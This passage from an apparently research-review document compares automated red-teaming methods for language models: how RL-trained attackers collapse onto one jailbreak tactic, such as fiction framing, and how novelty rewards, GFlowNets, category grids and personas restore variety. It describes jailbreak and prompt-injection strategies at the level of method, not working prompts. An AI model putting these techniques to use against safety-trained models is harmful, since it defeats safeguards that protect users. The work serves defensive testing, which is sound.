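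Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, offer a reason why a whole strategy becomes more likely at once. They studied training for maths and coding, and they count two outputs as the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond alike to other updates. In correct solutions to maths problems, these groups largely matched methods that a person would recognise. If attacks behave the same way, rewarding one thriller makes other thrillers more likely, including ones the attacker has never written.

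Huang and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate on a single strategy. They show that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with β. The same thing happens in the three-type example.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that restoring real variety probably requires a reward based on an attack's strategy or meaning. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a multi-message attack method, does this by rewarding strategies that are rare in the rest of a GRPO group.

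### Three runs measured against the starting point

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) adds the missing comparison with an untrained attacker. Tava set out to reproduce the collapse with a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with a very weak KL penalty of 0.005.

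After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 AdvBench requests that were not in its training data. Let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance between its attacks on request b after u updates. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0), summed over the requests

A value of 1 means the attacks on a request are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. The distances only compare attacks on the same request, so an attacker that treats all requests alike can't score as diverse just because the requests vary.

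Before training began, Tava set a criterion for reduced diversity. ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker's first-attempt success rate had to rise by at least ten percentage points. Tava also set limits on invalid attacks and on the defender's refusals of harmless requests. It measured success against the original defender so that changes in the defender would not affect the result. The table gives ADR and first-attempt success at each check.

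| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1; 4% | 1; 0% | 1; 0% |
| Round 4 | 1.08; 42% | 0.84; 4% | 0.79; 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67; 92% | 0.77; 38% | 0.79; 58% |
| Round 12 | 0.63; 85% | 0.61; 58% | 0.63; 77% |
| Round 12, ADR matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. The share of near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95) among attacks on the same request rose from 0–4.5% to 13–21%.

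Diversity rose before it fell. ADR peaked at 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and at 1.66 after two in Run 2, while Run 3 barely rose, to 1.01. One possible reason, based on the three-type example, is that early training may shift probability away from a common but unsuccessful kind of attack, which evens out the mix until another kind becomes dominant. Tava doesn't test this explanation. A tester who measured diversity only after the first few updates could wrongly conclude that training had increased it permanently.

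Part of the later fall in spread reflects longer prompts. By the last update, attacks had grown to 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times their original length, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. Tava therefore added a check that compares pairs of similar length, which puts the loss of spread at 28% to 32% instead of 37% to 39%. The intervals for these adjusted losses all exclude zero but include values below 25%, so spread probably still fell, though perhaps by less than a quarter. The length matching is also imperfect, because the longest band has no upper limit and contains nearly all the trained pairs in two of the runs.

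The stopping point makes the final figures look more certain than they are. Tava ended training at round 12 partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that the intervals of all three runs had dropped below 0.75. Stopping while ADR is low tends to exaggerate the loss, because ADR can recover, as it did in Run 1 when it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. The final checks used new samples, but these came from nearly the same attackers and repeated 47% to 74% of the texts from the preceding checkpoints. The consistent downward trend is therefore better evidence than the precise values of 0.61 to 0.63.

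Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families of strategy. Across the runs, the share that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. This is consistent with the thriller novels that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. But the runs differed greatly by the last update. In Run 1, 79% of the successes used fiction or a hypothetical, while most of Run 3's successes were spread across four families, with shares of 17% to 32%.

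The effective number of attack families, calculated from the published entropies, fell in Run 1 from between 2.7 and 4.7 over the first 20 updates to about 2 over the last four. It never fell below 2.7 in Run 2 or 3.5 in Run 3, yet both runs lost as much embedding spread as Run 1. Their attacks must have become more alike within families, or in ways that the families don't capture. The family labels are rough, because each attack gets only the family whose description has the closest embedding, but they suggest that ADR is a poor guide to how many strategies remain.

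### Does a moving defender keep the attacker varied?

In principle, a defender that learns should force the attacker to vary its prompts. Once the defender can resist the thriller plot, that plot earns less reward, and other strategies become more rewarding by comparison.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, according to GPT-4o's labels. The effective number of tactics was 1.9. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when it started from unrelated seed prompts. When a single model learned to play both attacker and defender, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks and the effective number was 4.6. However, a version of this self-play without a private reasoning step had the lowest diversity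 of all, so training against a defender that also learns was not enough by itself to keep attacks diverse.

Other teams have had less success training attackers against a single defender that was also learning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary experiments at OpenAI in which attackers trained this way often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Using many defenders with different strengths reduced the problem, because no single attack worked well on all of them. The attacks in Tava's study also became less varied while the defender was learning, but the study has no run with a fixed defender, so they might have become even less varied against one.

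These studies differ in their algorithms, prompts and measures of diversity, and Liu and colleagues also reward their attacker for keeping the intent of its seed prompt. A defender that also learns can probably slow the collapse of diversity in some set-ups, but developers can't rely on it to prevent a collapse.

### What the defender learns from narrow attacks

A narrow attacker gives its defender few examples of attacks other than its most common one. In the three-type example with β = 0.05, a batch of 64 successful attacks would contain about 55 formal letters, nine student excuses and usually no direct questions. A defender could learn to refuse the letters and still reveal the ending in response to one in five direct questions.

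Bullwinkel and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training a defender with their 14B attacker cut attack success by about 75% on HarmBench and on the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, and by 93% on WildGuardTest. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, attack success fell by only 39%, from 39.3% to 24.0%. It was 10.3% on the same prompts for a defender from AdvGame, a rival method. The team suggests that narrow attacks may explain the weak result on DAN, but they didn't train an otherwise identical defender on varied attacks, and AdvGame differs from their method in other ways.

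Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They trained one defender only on a fixed set of prompts and another by self-play. The first soon refused nearly all the harmful prompts in training, but it still failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 37.2% for the second. On DAN, their failure rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. The first defender also trained without an opponent that adapts, so the gap on WildJailbreak can't be attributed to diversity alone.

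Longer training against an attacker that has collapsed to a few strategies could make the defender overfit to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore chose the version of their defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off, after which neither model was improving.

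## Which methods make generated sets more diverse, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to stop attacker models from repeating one kind of prompt by rewarding novelty, giving the model a new goal each time, changing the target distribution for training, reserving a place for each category of prompt, or having the model write as different people. Most of these methods add variety, but they usually reduce attack success, take more computing time or are less reliable.

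### Six attackers on the same task

Beutel and colleagues ran the most useful side-by-side comparison. Their attacker models, each about the size of GPT-3.5, tried to get unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 test goals, which came from a collection of prompts by human red-teamers. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, scored the reply above 0.5.

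The table gives the average cosine distance between attacks, first for the whole embedding and then for the part that represents style. The team trained each method three times, and the figures after ± show how much the runs differed.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 96% ± 5 |
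| Curiosity reward | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 69% ± 42 |
| Separate goals, one step | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 89% ± 5 |
| Separate goals, multi-step | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 86% ± 9 |
| Separate goals, multi-step, style reward | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 79% ± 13 |

Plain prompting produced varied attacks, but they almost never worked. When the attacker was trained only for success, its attacks almost always worked but were nearly identical. The multi-step attacker with a style reward succeeded 79% of the time and kept 58% of the untrained attacker's overall diversity and 72% of its style diversity.

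The lower success rate may not matter much in practice, because the success-only and multi-step attackers both reach 100% if a tester counts only the best of the ten attempts at each goal. Three runs are too few to say much about the effect of the style reward, because without that reward the multi-step attacker's style diversity varied a lot from run to run.

### Rewards for novelty

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds three terms to the reward for success. One is a small bonus for unpredictable output. The other two penalize attacks for resembling earlier ones, measured by shared wording (self-BLEU) and by the cosine similarity of embeddings. The version that Beutel and colleagues tested compares each attack with those from the last ten batches of training.

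This version raised diversity from 0.02 to 0.08, but the team still found the attacks fairly uniform when they read them. It was also unreliable, with a high success rate on the first attempt at each goal that then dropped. The spread of 42 points over three runs would fit two runs that nearly always succeeded and one that mostly failed.

Rewarding an attacker for writing prompts that differ from recent batches may explain some of the uniformity. Suppose the attacker spends one week of training on thriller plots, the next on screenplays and the third on training courses. Its attacks always differ from older ones, so it keeps earning the novelty reward, but at any moment it writes only one kind. A tester would therefore get a broader set by saving prompts throughout training than by sampling from the final attacker, which would give a narrow one.

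Novelty rewards can also fail in the opposite direction, by producing diverse prompts that don't work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, combined the same kind of reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, two models with safety training, the attacker found no prompts that worked. Its prompts against Llama had a mean pairwise distance of 0.85, which would look like an excellent result if the success rate were left out. When every attack fails, the success term is the same for all of them, so the attacker can only increase its reward by making its prompts more unusual.

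In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried a diversity term in a more general setting. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, they wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester described in words, including goals it had never trained on. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, and held some back for testing. A large model wrote 100 specific examples of each goal and 20 ways to disguise it. Each instruction to the attacker combined a goal with one example and one disguise.

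Training the attacker, Qwen3-8B, without any diversity term raised its success from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on the held-out goals. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on the held-out goals. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. The loss of variety was probably small because the instructions already supplied so much, and the attacker tended to use the examples and disguises it was given.

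Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed collection of the untrained model's attacks. In one setting, this raised success on the held-out goals and made the successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's, with only a small loss on the training goals. But in the setting that had given the best results without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The team gave the two rewards equal weight and lacked the compute to try other weights, so better tuning might prevent the collapse. They also read attacks from training with the diversity reward and could not identify anything new in them.

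If attacks are compared only with a fixed collection, an attacker could find one prompt that resembles nothing in the collection and keep repeating it without losing reward. This evidently did not happen in the successful run, because its attacks were also further from each other.

### Separate goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues give the attacker less freedom to choose what to ask for. Their method has four steps:

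1. A language model writes a large number of goals, or extracts them from an existing dataset. For each goal it also writes a yes-or-no question that a judge can use to check the target's reply.
2. The attacker receives a goal and an example attack that states the goal plainly, and writes its own attack.
3. After the target replies, a message tells the attacker whether it succeeded and whether the attack was too similar to earlier ones, then asks for a different attack on the same goal.
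4. Training repeats this for five attempts per goal.

The first attempt receives a higher reward if it stays close to the example. This ties the attacker to a different starting point for each goal. Later attempts receive the style reward described earlier, and long prompts receive a lower reward.

The team multiplies these terms because the attacker could otherwise neglect one of them. An attack that scores 1 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets a reward of 0.1, whereas averaging the two scores would give it 0.55.

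However, the success term in the jailbreak experiment was the average of two scores, one from the goal's own question and one from the Moderation API. An attack that drew harmful text on some other subject could therefore earn up to half of the success reward, and the attackers often did only that. The one-step attacker succeeded 15% of the time when judged by the goals' own questions, and the multi-step attackers only 3%. The 79% in the table means that the attacker usually drew harmful text, but rarely the kind the goal specified. Giving an attacker 654 goals therefore doesn't guarantee tests of 654 different harms.

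A further experiment, with one run per method, suggests that the goals helped mainly by keeping the attacker's wording from converging. Rewarding the attacker for staying close to the example had a large effect on diversity, but rewarding it for answering the goal's question had little effect.

The method worked more as intended on prompt injection. No general classifier can tell whether a model has obeyed a planted instruction, such as adding a link to its answer, so the success reward came entirely from the goal's own question. Success rose from 2% for the untrained attacker to 32% with one step and 42% with several, or 35% with the style reward. Overall diversity barely fell. The one-step attacker used nearly the same words in all ten attempts at a goal, while the multi-step attackers' attempts became more varied as they went on.

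The drawback is a complicated reward with several parts to tune. Beutel and colleagues report that results differ greatly between runs and are sensitive to how the reward is set up.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues use a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a method that trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Two equally good attacks with equally natural wording should then appear equally often, instead of one of them taking over. The reward for a prompt x is

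R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ)

T(x) is the toxicity classifier's probability that the target's reply is toxic, averaged over several replies (as a geometric mean). p₀(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, which favours natural text. The constants β and γ control how strongly each factor counts. If p(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing x, training minimises

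loss = [ln(Z × p(x) / R(x))]²

where Z is a number that the model learns along the way. The loss is 0 for every prompt only if p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is exactly proportional sampling.

With γ = 1, this target is the prompt's original probability times exp(ln T(x)/β), the same distribution that training with a KL penalty aims for if the reward is ln T(x). It can therefore be just as concentrated on a few prompts. If two equally natural prompts have toxicity probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an attacker that matches the target writes the first 1.5 times as often when β = 1, but 58 times as often when β = 0.1. The way the attacker learns probably increases diversity more than the target does. The attacker trains on stored prompts from earlier in the run and on samples at different temperatures, as well as on its current output, so a rare success can keep influencing it.

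Even so, the GFlowNet alone did poorly against models with safety training. Few prompts received a high toxicity score, and the naturalness factor outweighed differences in toxicity score among those that did. Lee and colleagues give three almost equally effective requests, but the naturalness factor is at least e⁵⁷ times larger for the short one than for either of the longer ones, mainly because each extra word lowers a text's probability.

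They therefore added a second stage. They kept every prompt from the first stage that was toxic enough and natural enough, then went back to the original model and trained it to imitate them. A prompt that only just passed the threshold counted as much as the best one.

The table shows what happened when attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it and the team then tried their prompts on ten other models.

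| Attacker | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on ten other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, imitating examples | 18% | 8–27% |
| Trained for reward with a KL penalty | 98% | 91% on one, 0% on nine |
| Novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 23–77% |

The attacker in the second row wrote almost the same prompt every time, so its prompts either all worked on a new model or all failed. In nine cases out of ten, they all failed. The two-stage attacker's varied prompts worked at least some of the time on every model.

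The two-stage attacker's prompts were also more useful for defence. After Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to refuse them, their success rate fell from 85% to under 4%. The success rate of prompts that an untrained model wrote by imitating examples also fell, from 18% to under 2%. This is better evidence because Gemma had not trained on those prompts. When the team trained Gemma on any other method's prompts, the two-stage attacks still succeeded at least 81% of the time.

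Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet took about 42 hours of computing time for the first stage and about two for the second, compared with 103 hours for the novelty reward and 127 for plain reinforcement learning. The main weakness is that, for the models with safety training, the Llama Guard classifier both supplied the reward and measured the final success, so the attacker may have learned some prompts that the classifier counts as successful but that don't draw harmful responses.

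The diversity scores in this study are much higher than those Beutel and colleagues reported. For example, the two-stage attacker scored 0.68 against Llama-2-7b-chat. But the teams used different embedding models and tasks, so the higher scores don't show that GFlowNet attacks are more varied.

### Keeping the best prompt in each category

A search can also enforce variety by keeping an archive with one place for each kind of prompt. In 2024, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this idea to attacks on language models. Their main archive is a grid with ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, which makes 100 cells. The search repeats these steps:

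1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, and pick a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompt works badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit the new cell, first for the risk category and then for the style.
3. Discard the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt.
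5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

However well an attack works, it can replace only attacks in its own cell. But it can be rewritten for other cells, so a trick that works for fraud may also be used for burglary. This sharing makes the search more effective. Attacks succeeded less often when Samvelyan and colleagues allowed rewriting only within a cell or wrote every prompt from scratch.

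After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two less robust models.

The grid alone did not ensure varied wording. Without the similarity check in step 3, success rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures repetition, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had filled many cells with versions of the same effective prompt. This can happen because the search chooses the cell before the model writes the prompt, and never checks that the prompt belongs there. These success rates come from GPT-4, which classified replies only as safe or unsafe. A second evaluator, Llama Guard, also checked the risk category, and it rated 95% of the prompts from the standard search as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B. Neither evaluator checked the style. The similarity check discarded about 24% of the rewrites,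 which seems a small loss for nearly halving the repetition.

The high success rates also depend on being free to choose an easy request in each category. When the team instead assigned the 100 specific behaviours in JailbreakBench and wrote ten prompts for each, only eight of the 1,000 prompts worked according to that benchmark's classifier, and 66 according to Llama Guard. The method still beat PAIR, an attack in which a model repeatedly revises its prompt. An archive in which 95% of the prompts draw the intended type of harm shows that the target has some weakness in nearly every category, but not how it would respond to most requests in those categories.

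### What a fixed grid leaves out

An archive varies its prompts only along the axes its designers chose. Suppose the library's testers build a grid with two types of harm, spoilers and loan records, and two styles, casual messages and formal letters. The search could fill both spoiler cells with prompts that mention an essay and both loan cells with prompts that claim to come from staff. All four cells would then hold a working prompt, but the set would expose only two of the chatbot's four failure modes.

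It would probably never find that the chatbot also gives away endings in Welsh, because language is not an axis and the spoiler cells already hold successful prompts. It would also miss the instructions hidden in book reviews, because no cell requires prompts to include pasted text.

The testers could add an axis for language, but only if they already suspected that language matters. Each new axis also multiplies the number of cells to fill. Ten languages would turn the four cells into 40, and the original Rainbow Teaming grid of 100 cells into 1,000. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance, that the size of the grid limits the number of prompts, and that the search needs far more computing than simpler attacks.

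An archive can miss many prompts that work, even within its own categories. The team generated 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The success rate of the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the team ran the same search method against the retrained model, the new prompts reached a success rate of 39%. The held-out prompts had been found by attacking the original model, while the new search could look for prompts that still worked after retraining.

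### Writing as different people

With personas, researchers can vary prompts without first listing every way they might differ. Deng and colleagues added personas of red-teaming experts and ordinary users to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming that also rewrites prompts by risk category and style. In their 2025 experiment, GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers.

The team wrote four personas by hand. They also tested a version in which the model invents a new persona for each prompt, scores how well the new and current personas suit that prompt, and keeps the better one. Diversity in the table is one minus self-BLEU for single words.

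| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| With a political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| With a historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| With generated users | 15% | 0.67 |

All four fixed personas raised the success rate and lowered diversity, though the mother lowered it only slightly. Diversity probably fell because a single character brings the same vocabulary and interests to every prompt. The generated personas raised the success rate without lowering diversity, and the generated users gave the most varied wording. Testers should therefore get more variety if they change the persona often and use ordinary people as well as experts.

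Without RainbowPlus's own rewriting instructions, the success rate fell to 16% with generated expert personas and 8% with generated user personas, while diversity hardly changed.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) explains how using a persona differs from adding another column to a grid of categories named in advance. The model works out a tone, a motive and a situation from a short description of the persona, so it can produce combinations that no designer listed. But the variety still comes from what one model associates with a yoga instructor or a strategist, and the paper cites earlier studies in which personas led models to write stereotypes.

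The 2026 version covers six target models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemini families and again reports higher success than RainbowPlus with similar diversity. If a new persona scores the same as the current one, the program takes the new one. The team says this prevents the search from settling on a single high-scoring persona.

The team also built an interface in which people write their own personas and edit the model's suggestions. Eleven industry practitioners tried it. The suggestions led them to attacks they would not have thought of themselves, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. They were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote a persona in the first person, so a tool's instructions for writing personas could affect which harms its users test.

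*AutoRed* (2025) also uses personas, but to write new adversarial requests rather than rewrite existing ones. The requests are therefore not tied to the goals in a seed list, although the generator's tendencies still limit what it writes.

### Reading the OpenRT scores

In January 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *OpenRT*, a much broader comparison that put 37 attack methods into one framework and tested 20 models. They scored diversity as the mean pairwise cosine distance between successful prompts only. The table shows some of their results against GPT-5.2.

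| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 0.795 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| HADES | 0.0% | 0.604 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| CipherChat | 14.5% | 0.055 |
| JOOD | 65.0% | below 0.001 |
| CS-DJ | 15.0% | below 0.001 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.5% | below 0.001 |

Rainbow Teaming's low diversity score may result from its having only one successful prompt, rather than from writing virtually identical prompts for different requests, as Wang and colleagues conclude. They used the 200 standard behaviours from HarmBench, so a success rate of 0.5% means one success. The score is an average over all pairs of successful prompts, and a single prompt forms no pairs. The formula then gives 0 divided by 0, which a program may report as 0.

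This explanation is likely but not certain, because the published figures don't fully match the definition. HADES has no successes against GPT-5.2, so by that definition it should have no diversity score, yet its score is 0.604. The team may have used a different run for that figure or included unsuccessful prompts. If they did the same for Rainbow Teaming, their own explanation could still be right.

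JOOD had about 130 successes and CS-DJ about 30, enough to compare, so their text probably was almost identical. But both methods attack through images, and the images may have varied while the accompanying text stayed the same. A score based on text would not measure that variation.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because the 200 requests already differ greatly from each other. A method that leaves each request recognisable can score well even if it always uses the same tactic, while one that wraps every request in the same long template or code will score low because the wrapper dominates the embedding. EvoSynth's 0.820 therefore doesn't show that it found many kinds of weakness. To test that, the team would need to compare several attacks on the same request, as Tava did, or remove the goal from the embedding.

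Methods that used more tokens were not reliably more successful or more diverse. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates prompts, used 9.4 million tokens and reached a success rate of 11% and a diversity score of 0.528. X-Teaming scored much higher on both measures with at most about a third of the tokens.

Rainbow Teaming's results also varied widely between targets. Against Gemini 3 Pro, it succeeded on 147 of 200 requests (73.5%). Those successes would form more than 10,000 pairs, so a diversity score against that model would test the method much better than its score against GPT-5.2.

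## How do generated sets differ from human-written ones?

Developers often treat human-written prompts as the standard for generated ones, but direct comparisons are rare. In one of the oldest and most detailed, Perez and colleagues (2022) compared their generated questions with 2,598 human questions from BAD, a collection in which crowdworkers tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. They used samples of equal size, so sample size does not distort the diversity scores.

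### Crowdworkers and Gopher

The table shows the human questions and some of the generated sets. A large version of Gopher (280 billion parameters) and a small one (7 billion) wrote questions. The same judge rated the replies and the questions. A higher self-BLEU score means more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word runs |
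| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |
| Large model, no examples | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Large model, imitating examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Large model, reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Small model, no examples | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 | 79.3% |
| Small model, imitating the most successful examples | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 | 79.1% |

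None of the large model's sets beat the human questions on both difficulty and diversity. Its plain questions were slightly more varied than the human ones but drew far fewer offensive replies. The trained attacker with α = 0.4 drew slightly more of these replies than the human questions did, but its questions were more repetitive. The attackers with weaker penalties were even more repetitive.

The small model is an exception, reported only in an appendix. Its last set drew more offensive replies than the human questions and was more varied on all four of the paper's diversity measures. The 1.7-percentage-point difference in offensive replies could be due to chance with samples of this size, but the difference in diversity is large. However, all four measures compare only wording, and they sometimes rank sets differently. By the entropy of three-word runs, the human questions were more varied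 than every set from the large model.

Crowdworkers wrote offensive questions 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the large model's plain generation and at most 19.5% for its trained attackers. This gap may come at least partly from the task rather than from a basic difference between people and models. The crowdworkers were trying to provoke a chatbot, while the plain generator had only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone. In its last set, the small model also reached 36% without any training, by imitating different examples.

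The program showed the question-writing model five earlier questions at a time, picking each with a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply to that question was offensive. At T = 1, a question with r = 0.9 is about twice as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1. At T = 0.1, it is about 3,000 times as likely. As the team lowered T from 1 to 0.001, the share of offensive questions rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, while self-BLEU hardly changed.

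The crowdworkers relied more on offensive questions than the trained attacker did. Such questions make up about a third of the human set but account for about three quarters of its offensive replies. The other human questions drew an offensive reply only 4.8% of the time. For inoffensive questions from the attacker with α = 0.4, the rate was about 10%. (The paper attributes the underlying figures to α = 0.3, but they add up only for α = 0.4.)

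The offensiveness classifier may overstate how offensive the human questions were compared with the generated ones. Perez and colleagues trained it on BAD, the collection the human questions came from, so it learned to recognize offence in that collection and may have missed some in the generated questions.

### What the prompts ask about

These scores do not show whether the human-written and generated sets cover different subjects. The most frequent noun phrases in the large model's plain questions suggest that these were mostly about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, as its instruction would lead one to expect. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 noun phrases in generated questions that most often led to offensive replies, and 35 of them never occur in what people wrote in BAD. This is some evidence that the subjects differ, but the team had generated half a million questions,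 and a set that large will contain phrases that a much smaller one lacks, whoever wrote them.

Outside red teaming, the evidence is mixed on whether generated or human-written sets cover a wider variety of subjects. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares two sets of questions for a system that looks up documents before it answers. A model generated one set from the documents, and people supplied the other in a survey. The generated questions covered the whole collection, while people asked mostly about a small group of pages. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the human questions and 0.233 on the generated ones.

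By contrast, GPT-5.4, working alone, produced far fewer distinct ideas than people did on Nguyen and colleagues' creative questions. The two results are compatible because the question generator had a new document to work from each time, while GPT-5.4 had nothing to steer it away from its most common answer. A red-teaming generator that works through a long list of harms may therefore spread its prompts more evenly than people would, while one given only a short instruction is likely to repeat itself.

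### How the prompts ask

Developers who use generated prompts often complain that they are too tidy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026), a technical report, describes a pair of classifiers that screen messages before they reach a chatbot. Astroware AI trained them on about 1.26 million prompts, of which most were generated and a little over a third were harmful. The report warns that generated prompts tend to be grammatically uniform, overly explicit and unlike what real users type. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the harm.

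The generator also tended to write prompts about one length band longer than the team asked for. Suppose the library's testers want equal numbers of short, medium and long prompts. If the short ones come out medium, and the medium and long ones both come out long, the testers get no short prompts and twice as many long ones as they wanted.

The HaloGuard team made several corrections:

- It showed the generator an existing prompt on a related topic, so that the new prompt would pick up its length, tone and vocabulary.
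- It requested more short prompts than it needed, to offset the drift, and set limits so that terse, fragmentary prompts would survive.
- It had a model rewrite some of the prompts to sound more human.
- When translating prompts, it made the model name the register of the original first and then keep to it. Otherwise the model turned slang and clipped requests into polished sentences.

The team made these corrections in response to what it saw in its data, and it reports no test of how much closer they brought the prompts to real ones. The examples that the generator imitated were not all written by humans either. Their largest source, WildGuard, includes model-written prompts.

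*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) measures how real and generated queries differ in length, but it covers ordinary searches, not red-teaming prompts. It compares 1,000 real queries sent to a Danish question-answering system with three generated sets of the same size.

| Queries | Median words | Single word | 16 words or more | Keyword style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 5.5 | 8.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% |
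| GPT-5.2, chatty | 19 | 0% | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, keywords | 6 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewritten as questions | 14 | 0% | 39.4% | 4.8% |

The generated keyword set has nearly the same median length as the real queries, so generated queries are not always long. But the keyword set has almost no single words or long queries, and nearly all of it is in the same style, while real users mixed keywords, fragments and full sentences. An instruction to write shorter prompts can therefore correct the average length without reproducing the variety of lengths and styles.

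Two studies of other kinds of text suggest that models' output is also more uniform in embedding space. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found an average cosine distance of 0.30 between machine-written texts and 0.47 between human ones. However, the average distance between human and machine-written texts was 1.60, so their embeddings pointed in largely opposite directions. General-purpose embeddings rarely separate ordinary texts that far, so the embedding model had probably learned to tell the two sources apart, which could also have changed the distances within each.

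*RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses general-purpose embeddings to compare mistakes in mathematical solutions by people and by models. It reports a silhouette score, which for each item compares the average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Models' mistakes clustered more strongly than people's. The models' mistakes scored 0.52 and people's scored 0.33, where a score near 1 means tight clusters that are far apart. A second embedding model gave 0.49 and 0.35. The models' mistakes also spread over fewer directions in embedding space, even after all generators from the same family as the first embedding model were removed.

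Uniform text can still have a rich vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro and Maloney, 2025) compared texts by four ChatGPT models with texts by 240 people. The models differed from people on all six measures of vocabulary, and the newer models differed most. GPT-4.5 used a more varied vocabulary than the older models while writing less. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), 43% of the words in model-written research papers were distinct, compared with 26% in human-written ones. The model-written papers were shorter, which automatically raises this percentage, so the difference in vocabulary is probably smaller than it looks.

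The claim that attack prompts are more uniform when a model writes them rests mostly on analogy with text written for other purposes. Of these results on style, only those of Perez and colleagues come from prompts that testers used to provoke failures, and their wording scores don't support the claim. By self-BLEU, the prompts from untrained attacker models were less repetitive than the crowdworkers'. HaloGuard's observations concern safety prompts written to train a classifier, and the other results come from searches, essays, mathematics and research papers.

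### Which harms the prompts cover

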